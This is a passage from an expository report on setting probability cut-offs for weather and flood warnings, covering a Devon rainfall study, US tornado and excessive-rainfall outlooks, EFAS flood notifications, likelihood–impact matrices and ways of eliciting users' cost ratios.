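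An airline that plans for the most likely concentration is in effect using the first table, even if it has never written a table down.

### The test on Devon rain

Economou and colleagues tested the method on rainfall in Devon, England. They used daily totals at 12-hour intervals and one-day-ahead forecasts from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble. "Very low" meant up to 18 mm, "low" 18 to 25 mm, "medium" 25 to 30 mm and "high" more than 30 mm. They fitted their statistical model to 324 periods from the winter of 2012–13 and tested it on 278 periods from the following winter, updating it after each period.

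The study compared three sources of probabilities. The simplest was the categories' base rates, which were 88, 5, 2 and 5% in the fitting winter. With these rates alone, the end-user's table would require a yellow warning in every period. The second source was the uncorrected ensemble.

The third was a calibrated version of the ensemble. For each forecast, Economou and colleagues noted which of eight rainfall bands contained the most ensemble members. They then used past forecasts and Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each rain category after such a forecast. They added one to every count in the historical table so that combinations that had not yet occurred would not get a probability of zero.

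The raw ensemble was poorly calibrated. It gave too much probability to high rain and too little to the less extreme categories. The calibrated probabilities agreed with the observed frequencies to within sampling error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The calibrated model had the best Brier scores overall, but it improved on the raw ensemble only for very low and low rain.

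Over the test winter, both the end-user and the forecaster would have lost least with warnings based on the calibrated probabilities, more with the raw ensemble and most with the base rates. Calibration reduced the forecaster's losses much less than the end-user's, so its benefit depends on whose losses are counted. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) uses the probabilities from leading conventional and machine-learned weather models to choose the action with the smallest expected loss, and judges each model on the resulting decisions.

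With the calibrated probabilities, the two loss tables lead to quite different warnings:

| Band with the most members | End-user's level | Forecaster's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 mm | Green | Green |
| 5–10 mm | Yellow | Green |
| 10–15 mm | Yellow | Green |
| 15–18 mm | Amber | Yellow |
| 18–20 mm | Amber | Amber |
| 20–25 mm | Red | Amber |
| 25–30 mm | Red | Amber |
| Over 30 mm | Red | Amber |

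Applying these rules to the study's counts for the fitting winter shows what the end-user's caution would involve.

| Fitting winter, 324 periods | End-user's rule | Forecaster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with any warning | 113 | 18 |
| Warnings followed by very low rain | 75 | 4 |
| Red warnings | 13 | 0 |
| Periods of high rain left at green | 0 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

The end-user would be under a warning about a third of the time, and two-thirds of those warnings would be followed by very low rain, but every period of high rain would be preceded by at least a yellow warning. These figures somewhat overstate how well both rules perform, because the probabilities were fitted to data from the same winter.

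The forecaster's rule never leads to a red warning. Economou and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for a false red and to the uncertainty that remains even after the most extreme forecasts. But much of that uncertainty comes from the small sample. In the fitting winter, the band with the most members was 25–30 mm on four occasions and over 30 mm on one, and high rain followed all five times. Adding one to every count reduces the calibrated probability of high rain to about 62% for the 25–30 mm band and 40% for the band over 30 mm, so the heavier forecast gets the lower probability. A longer record might well have produced some red warnings.

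The study also ran the UK Met Office's first-guess tool, which takes a suggested warning colour from a likelihood–impact matrix, using raw ensemble fractions. Its warnings resembled those of the forecaster's rule, with only one red all winter. The study concludes that the tool may not suit risk-averse users. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the matrix, because the end-user's warnings used calibrated probabilities as well as different losses. It also does not show how well the Met Office warned the public, because human forecasters made the final decisions using other models and their own judgement.

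No loss table could reproduce the tool's warnings exactly. Expected loss is an average, so if amber is the best level for each of two forecasts, it must also be best for an even blend of them, and this is not always true of the tool's warnings. According to the formula in an earlier draft by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, the tool suggests at least amber if the chance of medium or high rain exceeds 40%, or if the chance of high rain alone exceeds 20%. A forecast with a 45% chance of medium rain and none of high rain gets amber, and so does one with a 25% chance of high rain and none of medium. An even blend of the two gets only yellow, because it has a 35% chance of medium or high rain and a 12.5% chance of high rain alone.

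The Devon results come from one county and two winters. One storm can affect several neighbouring periods, so the 278 test cases contain much less independent evidence than 278 unrelated cases would. The losses were invented, and the study used the same tables to choose the warnings and to score them. It therefore shows that calibrated probabilities served these hypothetical users better, but not that real users have such losses. It is somewhat reassuring that the draft's rule for the end-user differed from the published one in only one of the eight bands, even though the draft used a noticeably different loss table. For example, it assigned a loss of 30 instead of 12 to an amber warning before very low rain.

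The Met Office later tried the method on live forecasts. A project summary by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues shows a heavy rain warning from 11 August 2016 beside three automatic first guesses, each based on a different loss function. The published study suggests a service where users would enter their losses once and then receive their own warnings by text message.

### Earlier work on floods

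Flood researchers had already used expected loss to decide when to warn. *A theory of flood warning systems* (Krzysztofowicz, 1993) considers small communities near the head of a river, where floods arrive quickly and forecasts are very uncertain. The theory divides a local warning system into a monitor, a forecaster and a decider, and derives optimal rules for issuing warnings. It covers the choice between warning and not warning, and Economou and colleagues extended this choice to several levels.

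Martina, Todini and Libralon (2006), in *A Bayesian decision approach to rainfall thresholds based flood warning*, wanted a rule that a mayor could use without running a flood model. Italy's civil protection agency issued an alert when forecasters expected more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours over a small area. Such a rule produces many false alarms because it doesn't account for soil moisture, and dry soil can absorb far more rain. Martina and colleagues calculated separate rainfall triggers for dry, moderately wet and wet soil, and for different durations of rain.

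They simulated 10,000 years of hourly rain and river flow for the Sieve, a tributary of the Arno. Without an alert, the cost in their model is close to zero until the flow approaches a critical value, then rises steeply. An alert adds a fixed cost but makes the rise much smaller. They chose the rainfall trigger with the lowest expected cost across the simulated storms. This trigger is the amount of rain at which alerting and not alerting have the same expected cost. It is expressed in millimetres but acts as a probability cut-off, because more rain on equally wet soil makes a flood more likely.

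In a further 1,000 simulated years, the triggers caught nearly all floods up to nine hours ahead. They raised no false alarms up to six hours ahead, but at nine hours they raised alerts in about 10% of the cases without a flood. These results assume that the forecaster knows exactly how much rain is coming. Martina and colleagues expected uncertainty in the rain forecast to matter much more than errors in their models, so the triggers would probably perform considerably worse for a real mayor.

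### When the losses include lives

The main objection to the Bayes rule, which also applies to a single cut-off, is that some losses, above all deaths, are very hard to put a number on. Martina and colleagues thought that even the actual costs of flood damage were "probably impossible to be determined". Their cost curves represent how the people responsible perceive the damage, including the non-market harm from a missed alert. They suggest adjusting the curves with those people by examining which decisions the curves would have produced in past events. Harvey and colleagues list loss of life alongside lost profit and damaged reputation, but leave each decision-maker to combine them.

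If the greatest damage in the end-user's table were 1,000 instead of 100, with the cost of protection unchanged, the two-outcome cut-offs would fall from 8, 31 and 59% to about 1, 3 and 6%. Two officials whose values for preventing a death differed tenfold could therefore choose very different warning levels for the same forecast.

Economou and colleagues reply that nobody can examine losses that a service has not stated. They consider an agency "on shaky ground" if it cannot quantify its losses and submit them to outside scrutiny. In the draft they went further and denied such an agency the right to issue warnings at all. They don't expect the first numbers to be correct: "Sometimes it takes a 'wrong' value to flush out a better one." For example, after calculating in the draft that the forecaster's table would lead to a 25% chance of missing high rain, they suggested that the table might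 need revising.

A service cannot avoid valuing lives by leaving the losses out, since any cut-off implies a valuation. A rule that no loss table could reproduce is harder to defend. But precise loss figures could give an arbitrary choice undeserved authority. Economou and colleagues accept that the calculation will leave things out, and they would let a human forecaster overrule it.

A service can also use Taggart and Wilke's method, which replaces the full table with the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost at each severity threshold. With three levels above green, each with its own severity threshold, users supply three ratios instead of 16 losses. For the highest level, though, they still have to weigh possible deaths against an unnecessary evacuation.

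## Rules of thumb: probability ladders and likelihood–impact matrices

Most warning services use rules of thumb instead of calculating expected losses. Some use a probability ladder, which is a list of cut-offs for a single event. A ladder for heavy rain, for example, might have cut-offs at 10, 25 and 50%. Others use a likelihood–impact matrix, a grid with bands of probability in its rows, degrees of harm in its columns and a warning colour in each cell. A service can use either without stating the cost of a miss or a false alarm, but the cut-offs still imply such costs.

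### The American tornado outlook

The Storm Prediction Center, the part of the US National Weather Service that forecasts severe thunderstorms, issues daily outlooks with five categories: Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate and High. Its forecasters estimate the probability of a tornado, of damaging wind and of large hail within 25 miles of any point. They then use fixed tables to convert each probability into a category.

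Until March 2026 these tables were close to simple ladders. They now also depend on an intensity level, which describes how strong a tornado would probably be if one formed. The current tornado table comes from the Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Convective Outlooks*.

| Chance of a tornado within 25 miles | No intensity level | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Marginal | Marginal | Slight | Not used |
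| 5% | Slight | Slight | Enhanced | Not used |
| 10% | Slight | Enhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| 15% | Enhanced | Enhanced | Moderate | Moderate |
| 30% | Enhanced | Moderate | High | High |
| 45% | Enhanced | Moderate | High | High |
| 60% | Enhanced | High | High | High |

The Enhanced Fujita scale rates tornadoes from EF0 to EF5 by the damage they do. Where forecasters draw no intensity level, they expect mostly EF0 and EF1 tornadoes. Bentley explains in *Adding Intensity Information to SPC Outlooks* that a tornado is 5.5 times as likely to reach EF3 in a level 1 area as in an area with no level, and 11 times as likely in a level 2 area. Level 3 is for historic outbreaks, in which nearly 40% of tornadoes reach EF2.

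The old tables, in use from late 2014, had only one label for intensity, which forecasters could apply when the chance of an EF2 or stronger tornado within 25 miles was at least 10%. They could therefore never use it when the chance of a tornado of any strength was 5%, even if they expected any that formed to be violent. A 45% chance of mostly weak tornadoes used to count as High and is now Enhanced, while a 5% chance at level 2 has moved up from Slight to Enhanced.

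Some forecasts fall into a different risk category in 2026 than they did in 2025. A 10% chance of a tornado with no intensity level, for example, has dropped from Enhanced to Slight. Bentley's assurance that an Enhanced risk in 2025 will still be one in 2026 is therefore true of how often the center expects to use the category, but not of every forecast.

The center made similar changes for wind and hail. The National Weather Service's *Upcoming Changes to Storm Prediction Center (SPC) Day 1, 2, and 3* (2026) announced new wind probabilities of 75% and 90%. A 90% chance of damaging wind without an intensity level is now only Enhanced, whereas 60% was enough for Moderate under the old table.

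### Why a few per cent is a lot for a tornado

A 5% chance of a tornado is high enough to mention, even though the National Weather Service waits for 80% confidence before it issues a winter storm warning. The tornado probability covers only one day and a circle 25 miles in radius, about the size of a large metropolitan area. The Storm Prediction Center puts the normal daily probability at peak season only slightly above 2%, even in the most tornado-prone parts of the country. A 15% forecast is therefore about seven times the highest normal value.

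The outlook also covers many such circles. Suppose forecasters give 10% to every point in an area of 100,000 square miles. If their forecasts are well calibrated, on average 10,000 square miles will lie within 25 miles of a tornado. One circle covers about 1,960 square miles, so this is about the area around five tornadoes whose circles don't overlap. A state emergency manager can therefore expect several tornadoes in the area, even though each town has only a 10% chance of one within 25 miles.

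A low cut-off has to be justified by the losses, not by rarity alone, because the formula F / (F + M) doesn't include the base rate. A 5% cut-off is right for a user if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for a hospital that only has to test its generator, or a school that only has to check its shelter plan, but not for a city that would have to close for the day.

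The category also does not measure the danger to one house. If a tornado damages 5 square miles somewhere in the circle, a given house has about a 1 in 400 chance of being hit. If the probability of such a tornado is 10%, the overall chance that the house is hit is about 1 in 4,000. People can use the outlook to prepare, then take shelter if a tornado warning covers their area.

### Excessive rain in the United States

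The National Weather Service's Weather Prediction Center uses a true ladder for flash floods, the Excessive Rainfall Outlook. The level at any point depends on how likely it is that rain somewhere within 25 miles will pass a limit called "flash flood guidance". This guidance is the amount of rain in one, three or six hours that would probably fill local rivers and streams to their banks. The severity threshold therefore varies from place to place, while the probability cut-offs stay the same.

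The current cut-offs date from February 2022, and the National Weather Service's *Updating Excessive Rainfall Outlook Probability Definitions* (2022) lists the old and new values.

| | Marginal | Slight | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range before the change | 5–10% | 10–20% | 20–50% | 50% or more |
| Minimum since the change | 5% | 15% | 40% | 70% |

The service raised the cut-offs because excessive rain had been more frequent than the definitions implied. About 25% of the area under a Slight risk had been within 25 miles of excessive rain, although the definition allowed at most 20%. Better models had let forecasters draw smaller and more accurate risk areas, in which a larger share of points had excessive rain nearby. Forecasters were to keep drawing areas as before, so the change matched the stated cut-offs to their practice.

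In August 2026 the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Proposed Changes to the Excessive Rainfall Outlook* (2026) proposed a fifth category, Enhanced, with a cut-off of 25%. The new category would let forecasters signal a raised risk without the high-impact messages that accompany Moderate. The outlook still had four levels in mid-November, when *NOAA's Weather Prediction Center warns of level 3 Florida Weather Flooding threat* (Carter, 2026) described the threat to parts of Florida's Atlantic coast as level 3 out of 4.

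The proposal aims in part to match the Storm Prediction Center's five-level scale. Its categories would have the same names and numbers but different probabilities. The next table gives the lowest probability for each category, using intensity level 2 for tornadoes and wind.

| Category | Tornado | Damaging wind | Excessive rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Enhanced | 5% | 15% | 25% (proposed) |
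| Moderate | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| High | 30% | 60% | 70% |

Different cut-offs can be sensible because a missed tornado is usually worse than a missed flash flood. But an emergency manager who hears "level 4" for both cannot assume that they are equally likely.

### River floods in Europe

The European Flood Awareness System, EFAS, alerts national authorities to floods on larger rivers. Its main severity threshold is the flow that a river exceeds on average once in five years. According to the guide to version 5.6, from February 2026, EFAS sends a formal notification when all of these conditions hold:

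- The probability of exceeding the five-year flow is at least 50%.
- The flood would start more than 48 hours and less than seven days ahead.
- The river drains more than 1,000 km² at that point.

When a forecast does not meet the timing or basin-size criteria, EFAS can still issue an informal notification if the probability is at least 40%. The officer on duty must also consider the event relevant, according to Casado Rodríguez in *EFAS meteorological inputs and flood notifications*. Flash floods in smaller basins have a separate cut-off of 30%.

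The formal rule used to be more complicated. In *A skill assessment of the European Flood Awareness System notifications*, Casado Rodríguez, Carton De Wiart and colleagues (2023) describe a version that required a basin larger than 2,000 km², a single-run forecast above the five-year flow, and an ensemble probability of at least 30% in three consecutive forecasts. They planned to use forecasts from October 2020 to October 2022 at more than 2,300 stations to find the criteria that gave the most skilful notifications. EFAS version 5.2 introduced "optimised criteria" based on one total probability from all its weather forecasts (EFAS, 2024).

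The 1,327 floods the study counted in those two years came from a simulation driven by observed weather, not from river gauges. A rule tuned on these simulated floods accounts for errors in the weather forecast but not in the river model.

"Skill" also conceals a judgement about costs. By default, the project's code, *EFAS skill assessment*, gives equal importance to the share of floods that had a notification and the share of notifications that a flood followed. It combines them in the F1 score:

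F1 = 2 × hits / (floods + notifications).

Suppose EFAS sends one more notification, for a flood with probability p. On average, this adds 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half of F1. The best cut-off is therefore half the highest achievable F1. The 1,000 invented rain forecasts reach their highest F1, 0.47, with the 25% cut-off, which is close to half of 0.47.

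A cut-off chosen this way rises as forecasts improve, even if costs stay the same. If the probabilities are calibrated, it also stays below 50% unless the forecasts are perfect. The 50% cut-off in the EFAS rule suggests either that the system's probabilities were too high or that the final tuning put more weight on avoiding false alarms. Casado Rodríguez notes that formal notifications are more likely to miss a flood than to raise a false alarm. That may suit authorities with their own flood forecasts, but those that depend on EFAS for early notice might prefer a lower cut-off.

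### Likelihood–impact matrices

A ladder deals with one event at a time, but a storm may bring probable minor disruption and a slight chance of disaster. The UK Met Office began using likelihood–impact matrices for weather warnings more than a decade ago. Taggart and Wilke report that the World Meteorological Organization has endorsed the approach and that the weather services of Indonesia, South Africa and Barbados also use it. Canada's colour-coded alerts, introduced in late 2025, also combine expected impact with the forecaster's confidence.

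The Flood Forecasting Centre, which serves England and Wales, publishes its matrix in full. This version is from its April 2026 *Flood Guidance Statement* guide.

| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor | Significant | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

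The columns describe harm rather than water levels. A "minor" flood affects individual properties and briefly disrupts local travel, while a "severe" one endangers life, cuts off communities and damages buildings on a large scale. The same rainfall can therefore belong in one column if it falls on a city and another if it falls on farmland.

Yellow may mean that minor flooding is probable or that there is a remote chance of a severe flood. The centre advises users to look at the likelihood and impact instead of the colour, because each combination might call for a different response. For example, a council could put out road signs if minor flooding is probable, or check who would be on call if there is a remote chance of a severe flood.

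The likelihood bands have names but no percentages. In the centre's list of phrases, "possible but not expected" means very low likelihood, but elsewhere the same guide uses it for a low likelihood of severe impacts. When impacts are severe, very low likelihood gives yellow and low likelihood gives amber, so two careful readers could assign different colours to the same forecast. The centre also bases its statement on a reasonable worst case and warns that floods will often turn out less severe than forecast.

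Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026) report in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* that British agencies use similar matrices in different ways. The agencies have agreed on common language, and the centre planned to change its matrix in time for winter 2026–27. It has also tried using ensembles to estimate likelihood more objectively.

The Met Office's first-guess tool divides likelihood into four bands, with cut-offs at 20, 40 and 60%. It finds the warning colour for each level of impact and suggests the most severe of these colours.

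### Faults in the matrices, and a repair

Taggart and Wilke find two faults in the Met Office's published matrix that could produce absurd warnings. One is that some cells in the bottom row are yellow, even though that row covers every likelihood below 20%, with no lower limit. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of severe weather on a calm day falls in this row, so a forecaster who followed the matrix literally would keep the country under a permanent yellow warning. The flood matrix has the same feature. In practice the Met Office avoids the problem because its tool and forecasters require some minimum probability before they warn.

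The other fault arises when the columns treat "moderate", "severe" and "extreme" as separate classes. A forecast can then spread its probability so thinly that no class reaches a cut-off. Taggart and Wilke demonstrate this with two forecasts for a service that warns only when at least one class has a probability of 10% or more.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 9% | 11% |
| Severe | 9% | 0% |
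| Extreme | 9% | 0% |
| Warning with separate classes | None | Yellow |
| Moderate or worse | 27% | 11% |
| Severe or worse | 18% | 0% |
| Extreme | 9% | 0% |
| Warning with nested classes | At least yellow | Yellow |

Forecast A is more dangerous at every severity threshold, yet it gets no warning when the classes are treated separately. The same fault can make a warning disappear as the outlook worsens. If a forecaster moves 2 of forecast B's 11 percentage points from moderate to severe weather, the moderate class drops to 9% and the yellow warning is withdrawn.

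Nesting the severity classes, so that each one includes everything worse, fixes this problem. Taggart and Wilke illustrate it with an imaginary service that warns Sydney of heavy rain over 24 hours. Its severity thresholds are 100, 150 and 200 mm, and its likelihood bands are "unlikely" (below 10%), "possible" (10 to below 40%), "likely" (40 to below 70%) and "very likely" (70% or more). For each threshold, the forecaster finds the probability of exceeding it and marks the matching cell. The service then issues the highest colour among the marked cells. In their example, the chance of more than 100 mm is 66%, so the forecaster marks "likely" in that column. After the forecaster marks the other two columns, the highest colour is orange.

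The framework also requires that the bottom row of a service's matrix and the column for negligible weather carry no warning, and that the colour never become less serious as likelihood or severity increases. With nested classes, these conditions guarantee that a worse forecast never gets a lower warning. The colours can vary with lead time.

Because the bottom row of the Sydney matrix is blank, a 9% chance of more than 200 mm cannot trigger a warning by itself, although the chance of exceeding a lower threshold might. If missing such a flood would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the right cut-off is about 2%. The Flood Forecasting Centre uses its yellow cell for very unlikely severe floods to give several days' notice, which is reasonable. A service that wants to keep this option could add a band from 2 to 10% and leave only the probabilities below 2% blank. Taggart and Wilke's framework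 permits any number of bands.

Critics had found problems with matrices in other fields long before. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), a mathematical critique of their use in risk management, shows that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The flood matrix can do this if its likelihood bands are split at 20, 40 and 60%. A 39% chance of a minor flood costing €9 million is then green, with an expected loss of €3.5 million, while a 41% chance of one costing €2 million is yellow, with an expected loss of €0.8 million.

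Cox found that matrices do worst when more severe risks are less frequent, as is usual in weather. His criticism applies most directly to organisations that use a matrix to decide which risks to spend money on. A warning service has a somewhat different task, because it should consider only the losses that a warning can prevent. But it also loses information when it puts very different forecasts in the same cell.

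### Whether these rules could minimise expected loss

Any ladder for a single event could be the best rule for some user. Each cut-off implies a ratio between the regret from staying one level too low when the event happens and the regret from going one level too high when it doesn't. For the excessive rainfall ladder, these ratios are 19 at the 5% cut-off, 5.7 at 15%, 1.5 at 40% and 0.43 at 70%. The 70% cut-off is therefore best only if moving unnecessarily from Moderate to High is more than twice as bad as staying at Moderate before a flood. This could be true if a High risk prompts expensive action and Moderate already prompts most of the useful precautions.

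Matrices are different because a forecast can reach the same colour in several ways. Under the Met Office tool's rule for heavy rain, one forecast can be amber because medium rain is probable, and another because there is a smaller chance of high rain. The average of the two can be yellow, which cannot happen under an expected-loss rule. A forecaster who considers two weather models equally credible could therefore find that both give amber, yet have to issue yellow after averaging their probabilities.

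The flood matrix has the same two routes to amber and fails in the same way if its bands follow the Met Office percentages. The new tornado table can fail too. Suppose one model gives a 30% chance of a tornado at intensity level 1, and an equally credible model gives 15% at level 2. Both forecasts are Moderate. They imply the same chance of an EF3 or stronger tornado, because the second forecast has half the tornado probability but twice the share of intense tornadoes.

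The combined chance of a tornado is 22.5%, which falls in the 15% row. Two-thirds of that probability comes from the level 1 model, so a tornado would be about 7.3 times as likely to reach EF3 as one in an area with no intensity level. This is closer to level 1's factor of 5.5 than to level 2's factor of 11. A forecaster who picks the closer level rates the risk Enhanced, although the chance of an intense tornado has not changed. One who rounds up to level 2 keeps the risk at Moderate.

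Nesting does not solve this problem, because Taggart and Wilke's service still issues the highest colour from any column. In the Sydney matrix, only the step from no warning to yellow avoids the problem. Rain above 150 or 200 mm is also above 100 mm, so that step depends on a single cut-off, a 10% chance of more than 100 mm.

The fault lies in the word "or". Take a matrix that gives amber for a 40% chance of significant or worse flooding, or for a 20% chance of severe flooding. By the usual formula, these cut-offs mean that staying at yellow before a significant flood is 1.5 times as bad as an unneeded amber, and staying at yellow before a severe flood is 4 times as bad. A service that accepts both numbers should issue amber when

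1.5 × P(significant) + 4 × P(severe) > P(neither).

This simplifies to issuing amber if the chance of significant or worse flooding plus the chance of severe flooding exceeds 40%, which a forecaster could check without a computer. For a forecast of 20% significant and 12% severe, the total is 32 + 12 = 44%, so this rule gives amber. The matrix gives yellow, because 32% is below 40% and 12% is below 20%. The two rules agree when all the flood probability is in one class and differ most when it is spread across both.

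The disagreements probably matter little in practice, because they occur near the borders between colours, where choosing the wrong level does the least harm, and forecasters can overrule the matrix. The sum is safer for an automatic system that issues thousands of local warnings without review.

### The case for rules of thumb

A service can adopt a ladder or a matrix without agreeing on the value of a life. People who would never accept the same loss table may still agree that a 40% chance of flash flooding should be rated a Moderate risk. The cut-off implies a cost ratio, but its supporters can accept it for different reasons. Invented losses easily changed the warnings in Devon, so a service may reasonably trust its experience of particular cut-offs more than a table of losses that nobody has measured.

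Services can also choose a rule by how often it would produce each warning level. The Storm Prediction Center reports that somewhere in the country is under at least a Slight risk on about 200 days a year, at least an Enhanced risk on 80 to 85, at least a Moderate risk on about 14 and a High risk on 2 or 3. When it redesigned its tables, it aimed to keep these frequencies the same so that users would not have to relearn what each category means. A loss table does not let a service control how often it warns. The end-user's table for Devon would have produced some warning in a third of all periods.

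Fixed rules are also easier to explain. The Storm Prediction Center's conversion rules all fit into four small tables, which a broadcaster or emergency manager can check against the day's probabilities. Before the 2026 change, its forecasters made intensity forecasts internally for more than four years, and the National Weather Service reports that they could distinguish the levels with skill. A loss table is harder to test this way because someone must also defend every loss in it.

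Rules of thumb let forecasters use their judgement at specified points. An EFAS officer can send an informal notification for a relevant flood that does not meet the formal criteria, and Met Office forecasters can reject a first guess. If officers and forecasters record their reasons, their service can later check whether the exceptions improved on the rule.

Auditing a warning scheme requires numbers, however. The National Weather Service could correct its rainfall ladder in 2022 because it had published percentages to compare with observations. Taggart and Wilke note that the Met Office checks its impact-based warnings subjectively, and that a recent attempt at more objective checks ran into difficulties. When neither the probability nor the impact is precisely defined, nobody can tell whether a forecaster followed the matrix.

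### Inferring an unstated cut-off

If a service has never stated its cut-off, an analyst can still infer something about it from past warnings. If the service archives its forecasters' probabilities, the analyst can look for the probability above which they usually warned. The frequency of events after warnings tends to be higher than the cut-off, because most warnings are issued at probabilities above it. For this reason, the National Weather Service set the lower limit for a Slight risk at 15%, although excessive rain had occurred near about 25% of the area in that category.

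Without archived probabilities, the hits and false alarms can still give an estimate. Taggart and colleagues take up this problem in an appendix to their 2022 paper on scoring tiered warnings. A common approach comes from signal detection theory, which treats the forecaster's evidence as a single number. That number follows one bell curve on days with an event and another, lower on the scale but equally wide, on quiet days. The service warns whenever the number passes a certain point. At that point,

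cut-off = o × h₁ / (o × h₁ + (1 − o) × h₀),

where o is the base rate, h₁ is the height of the event-day curve and h₀ is the height of the quiet-day curve.

With a 25% cut-off on the 1,000 invented forecasts, the service detected 51% of events. The warning point is therefore almost exactly at the middle of the event-day curve, where a standard bell curve has a height of 0.399. The service warned on 9% of quiet days, so the point is 1.34 standard deviations above the middle of the quiet-day curve, where the height is 0.162. With these heights and a base rate of 12%, the formula gives 25%, matching the cut-off. The same calculation works fairly well for the other two cut-offs.

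| Actual cut-off | Probability of detection | Share of quiet days with an alert | Inferred cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.24 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.09 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.02 | 50% |

The close agreement is partly luck. The invented forecaster states only four probabilities, so any cut-off above 15% and up to 35% would have produced the same record as 25%. Real evidence may not follow two equally wide bell curves. If a service's forecasters use different cut-offs, the service will appear to use a single cut-off somewhere between them.

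The method can also find the cut-off implied by a performance target. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims to detect at least 70% of fire weather events with a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4. If a service just met both targets and events occurred on 5% of days, its implied cut-off would be 24%. For base rates from 1 to 20%, the cut-off ranges only from about 20 to 31%. Such a service would be treating a missed day of dangerous fire weather as between two and four times as bad as a false alarm. Fire agencies and the public could then examine and dispute that ratio.

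## How users set the cut-offs, and what one alert does for users who differ

A service can ask its users which mistakes they fear more instead of inferring this from old warnings. It can ask them for the cost ratio, let them adjust a loss table, show them past results at different cut-offs, or ask them about hypothetical forecasts. The answers depend a good deal on the method, and users often disagree widely on the same question.

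### Asking how much worse a miss is

Taggart and Wilke illustrate the most direct method with a fictitious town on a river. The town wants flood warnings at three river heights, and for each height the service asks residents how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm. The service then converts each answer into a cut-off with the formula F / (F + M), where F is how bad a false alarm is and M is how bad a miss is.

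| River height | What happens | Miss compared with false alarm | Cut-off | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | The low causeway floods and traffic backs up | Equally bad | 50% | Yellow |
| 4 m | Low-lying areas flood and the primary school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% | Orange |
| 6 m | Floodwater isolates a third of the town | 4 times as bad | 20% | Red |

Taggart and Wilke give the cut-off for the red warning as 25% in one place. This is a slip, because a ratio of 4 gives 20%, the figure they use everywhere else.

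Here red requires a lower probability than yellow, because each colour has its own severity threshold and the town worries more about failing to warn of the worst floods. If all the colours warned of the same event, a higher colour would always require a higher probability.

Residents can easily answer a different question from the one the service needs answered. When asked about a missed 6 m flood, they may think of everything the flood would destroy, including what no warning could save. They may also compare a red warning with no warning at all, although a town that gets no red warning will often have had an orange one.

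The service can catch some of these errors by checking the answers against each other. In the same consultation, residents say how important it is to get each of the three decisions right, and their answers are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 10. Taggart and Wilke use these weights to score forecasts and to show forecasters where to concentrate their effort. A false alarm scores the weight times the cut-off, and a miss scores the weight times one minus the cut-off. Read as losses, the scores look like this:

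| Decision | Weight | Loss from a false alarm | Loss from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow or not | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Orange or not | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Red or not | 10 | 2 | 8 |

An unnecessary evacuation therefore counts only four times as much as putting out detour signs for nothing. Many residents would probably reject that. If they decided it was 40 times as bad as the unneeded signs, its loss would rise to 20. If they still thought a miss was four times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation, the cut-off would stay at 20% and the weight for red would have to rise from 10 to 100. If they left the loss from a miss at 8, the cut-off would rise to 71%. The town's two sets of answers don't show which of these residents would choose, so the service would have to ask.

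### Adjusting a loss table or choosing from a record

Users can also adjust a loss table on a screen that shows the resulting warnings. The five-number formula from Economou and colleagues suits this method because a user can change one number without filling in 16 cells.

The screen is useful because small changes can have effects that are hard to guess from the table. In the simplified version of the end-user's table, with only very low and high rain, yellow was the best level when the probability of high rain, p, was between 8 and 31%. Suppose acting on a yellow warning costs the user 8 units instead of 4. The expected losses are now 100p for green, 8 + 48p for yellow and 12 + 22p for amber. Yellow becomes better than green at 8 / 52, and amber becomes better than yellow at 4 / 26. Both are 15%, so the user would go straight from green to amber.

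A user who dislikes that result can keep changing the numbers in the table until the familiar warnings come back. The table then reflects the user's habit and can no longer be used to test it. Starting values also matter, since people tend to stay close to the first values they see. A service could reduce both problems by asking for the losses before showing the warnings, and by recording every later change and the reason for it.

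Aid agencies have a similar tool. *Evaluating impact-based forecasting models for tropical cyclone anticipatory action* (2025) compares two models that agencies use to decide whether to act before a cyclone reaches the Philippines or Bangladesh. An interactive portal lets users see how the decision changes with the trigger, the lead time and the margin they allow for uncertainty. Both models had low accuracy for the test case, Typhoon Kammuri in 2019, so anyone choosing a trigger this way also needs to know how often the model has been right.

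Other users may prefer to choose a cut-off from a record of hits and false alarms, because they then don't have to specify any costs. The totals can mislead them, however, and the extra hits and false alarms at each step are a better guide. In the 1,000 invented rain forecasts, lowering the cut-off from 25 to 10% raises the probability of detection from 0.51 to 0.71, which looks like a large improvement but doesn't show how many false alarms were added.

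| Change in cut-off | Extra hits | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 25% | 35 | 65 | 1.9 |
| From 25% to 10% | 24 | 136 | 5.7 |

A user who accepts the first trade but refuses the second considers a miss between about 2 and 6 times as bad as a false alarm.

The cut-off a user chooses may well also depend on which false-alarm statistic they see. Ambühl (2008), in *Optimization of Warning Systems based on Economic Criteria*, a report for the Swiss weather service, argues that the false alarm ratio is mainly the issuer's concern, because it measures the quality of the warnings. A business cares more about how many quiet days it loses to unneeded precautions. In the invented example, with a 10% cut-off, 72% of alerts are false, but only 24% of quiet days have a false alert.

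There may be no useful record of the most severe events. If a river passes 6 m once in five years, a 20-year archive contains about four such floods, and detecting one more or one fewer of them would change the probability of detection by 25 percentage points. The service then has to rely on simulated or smaller floods.

### Hypothetical forecasts and a real winter

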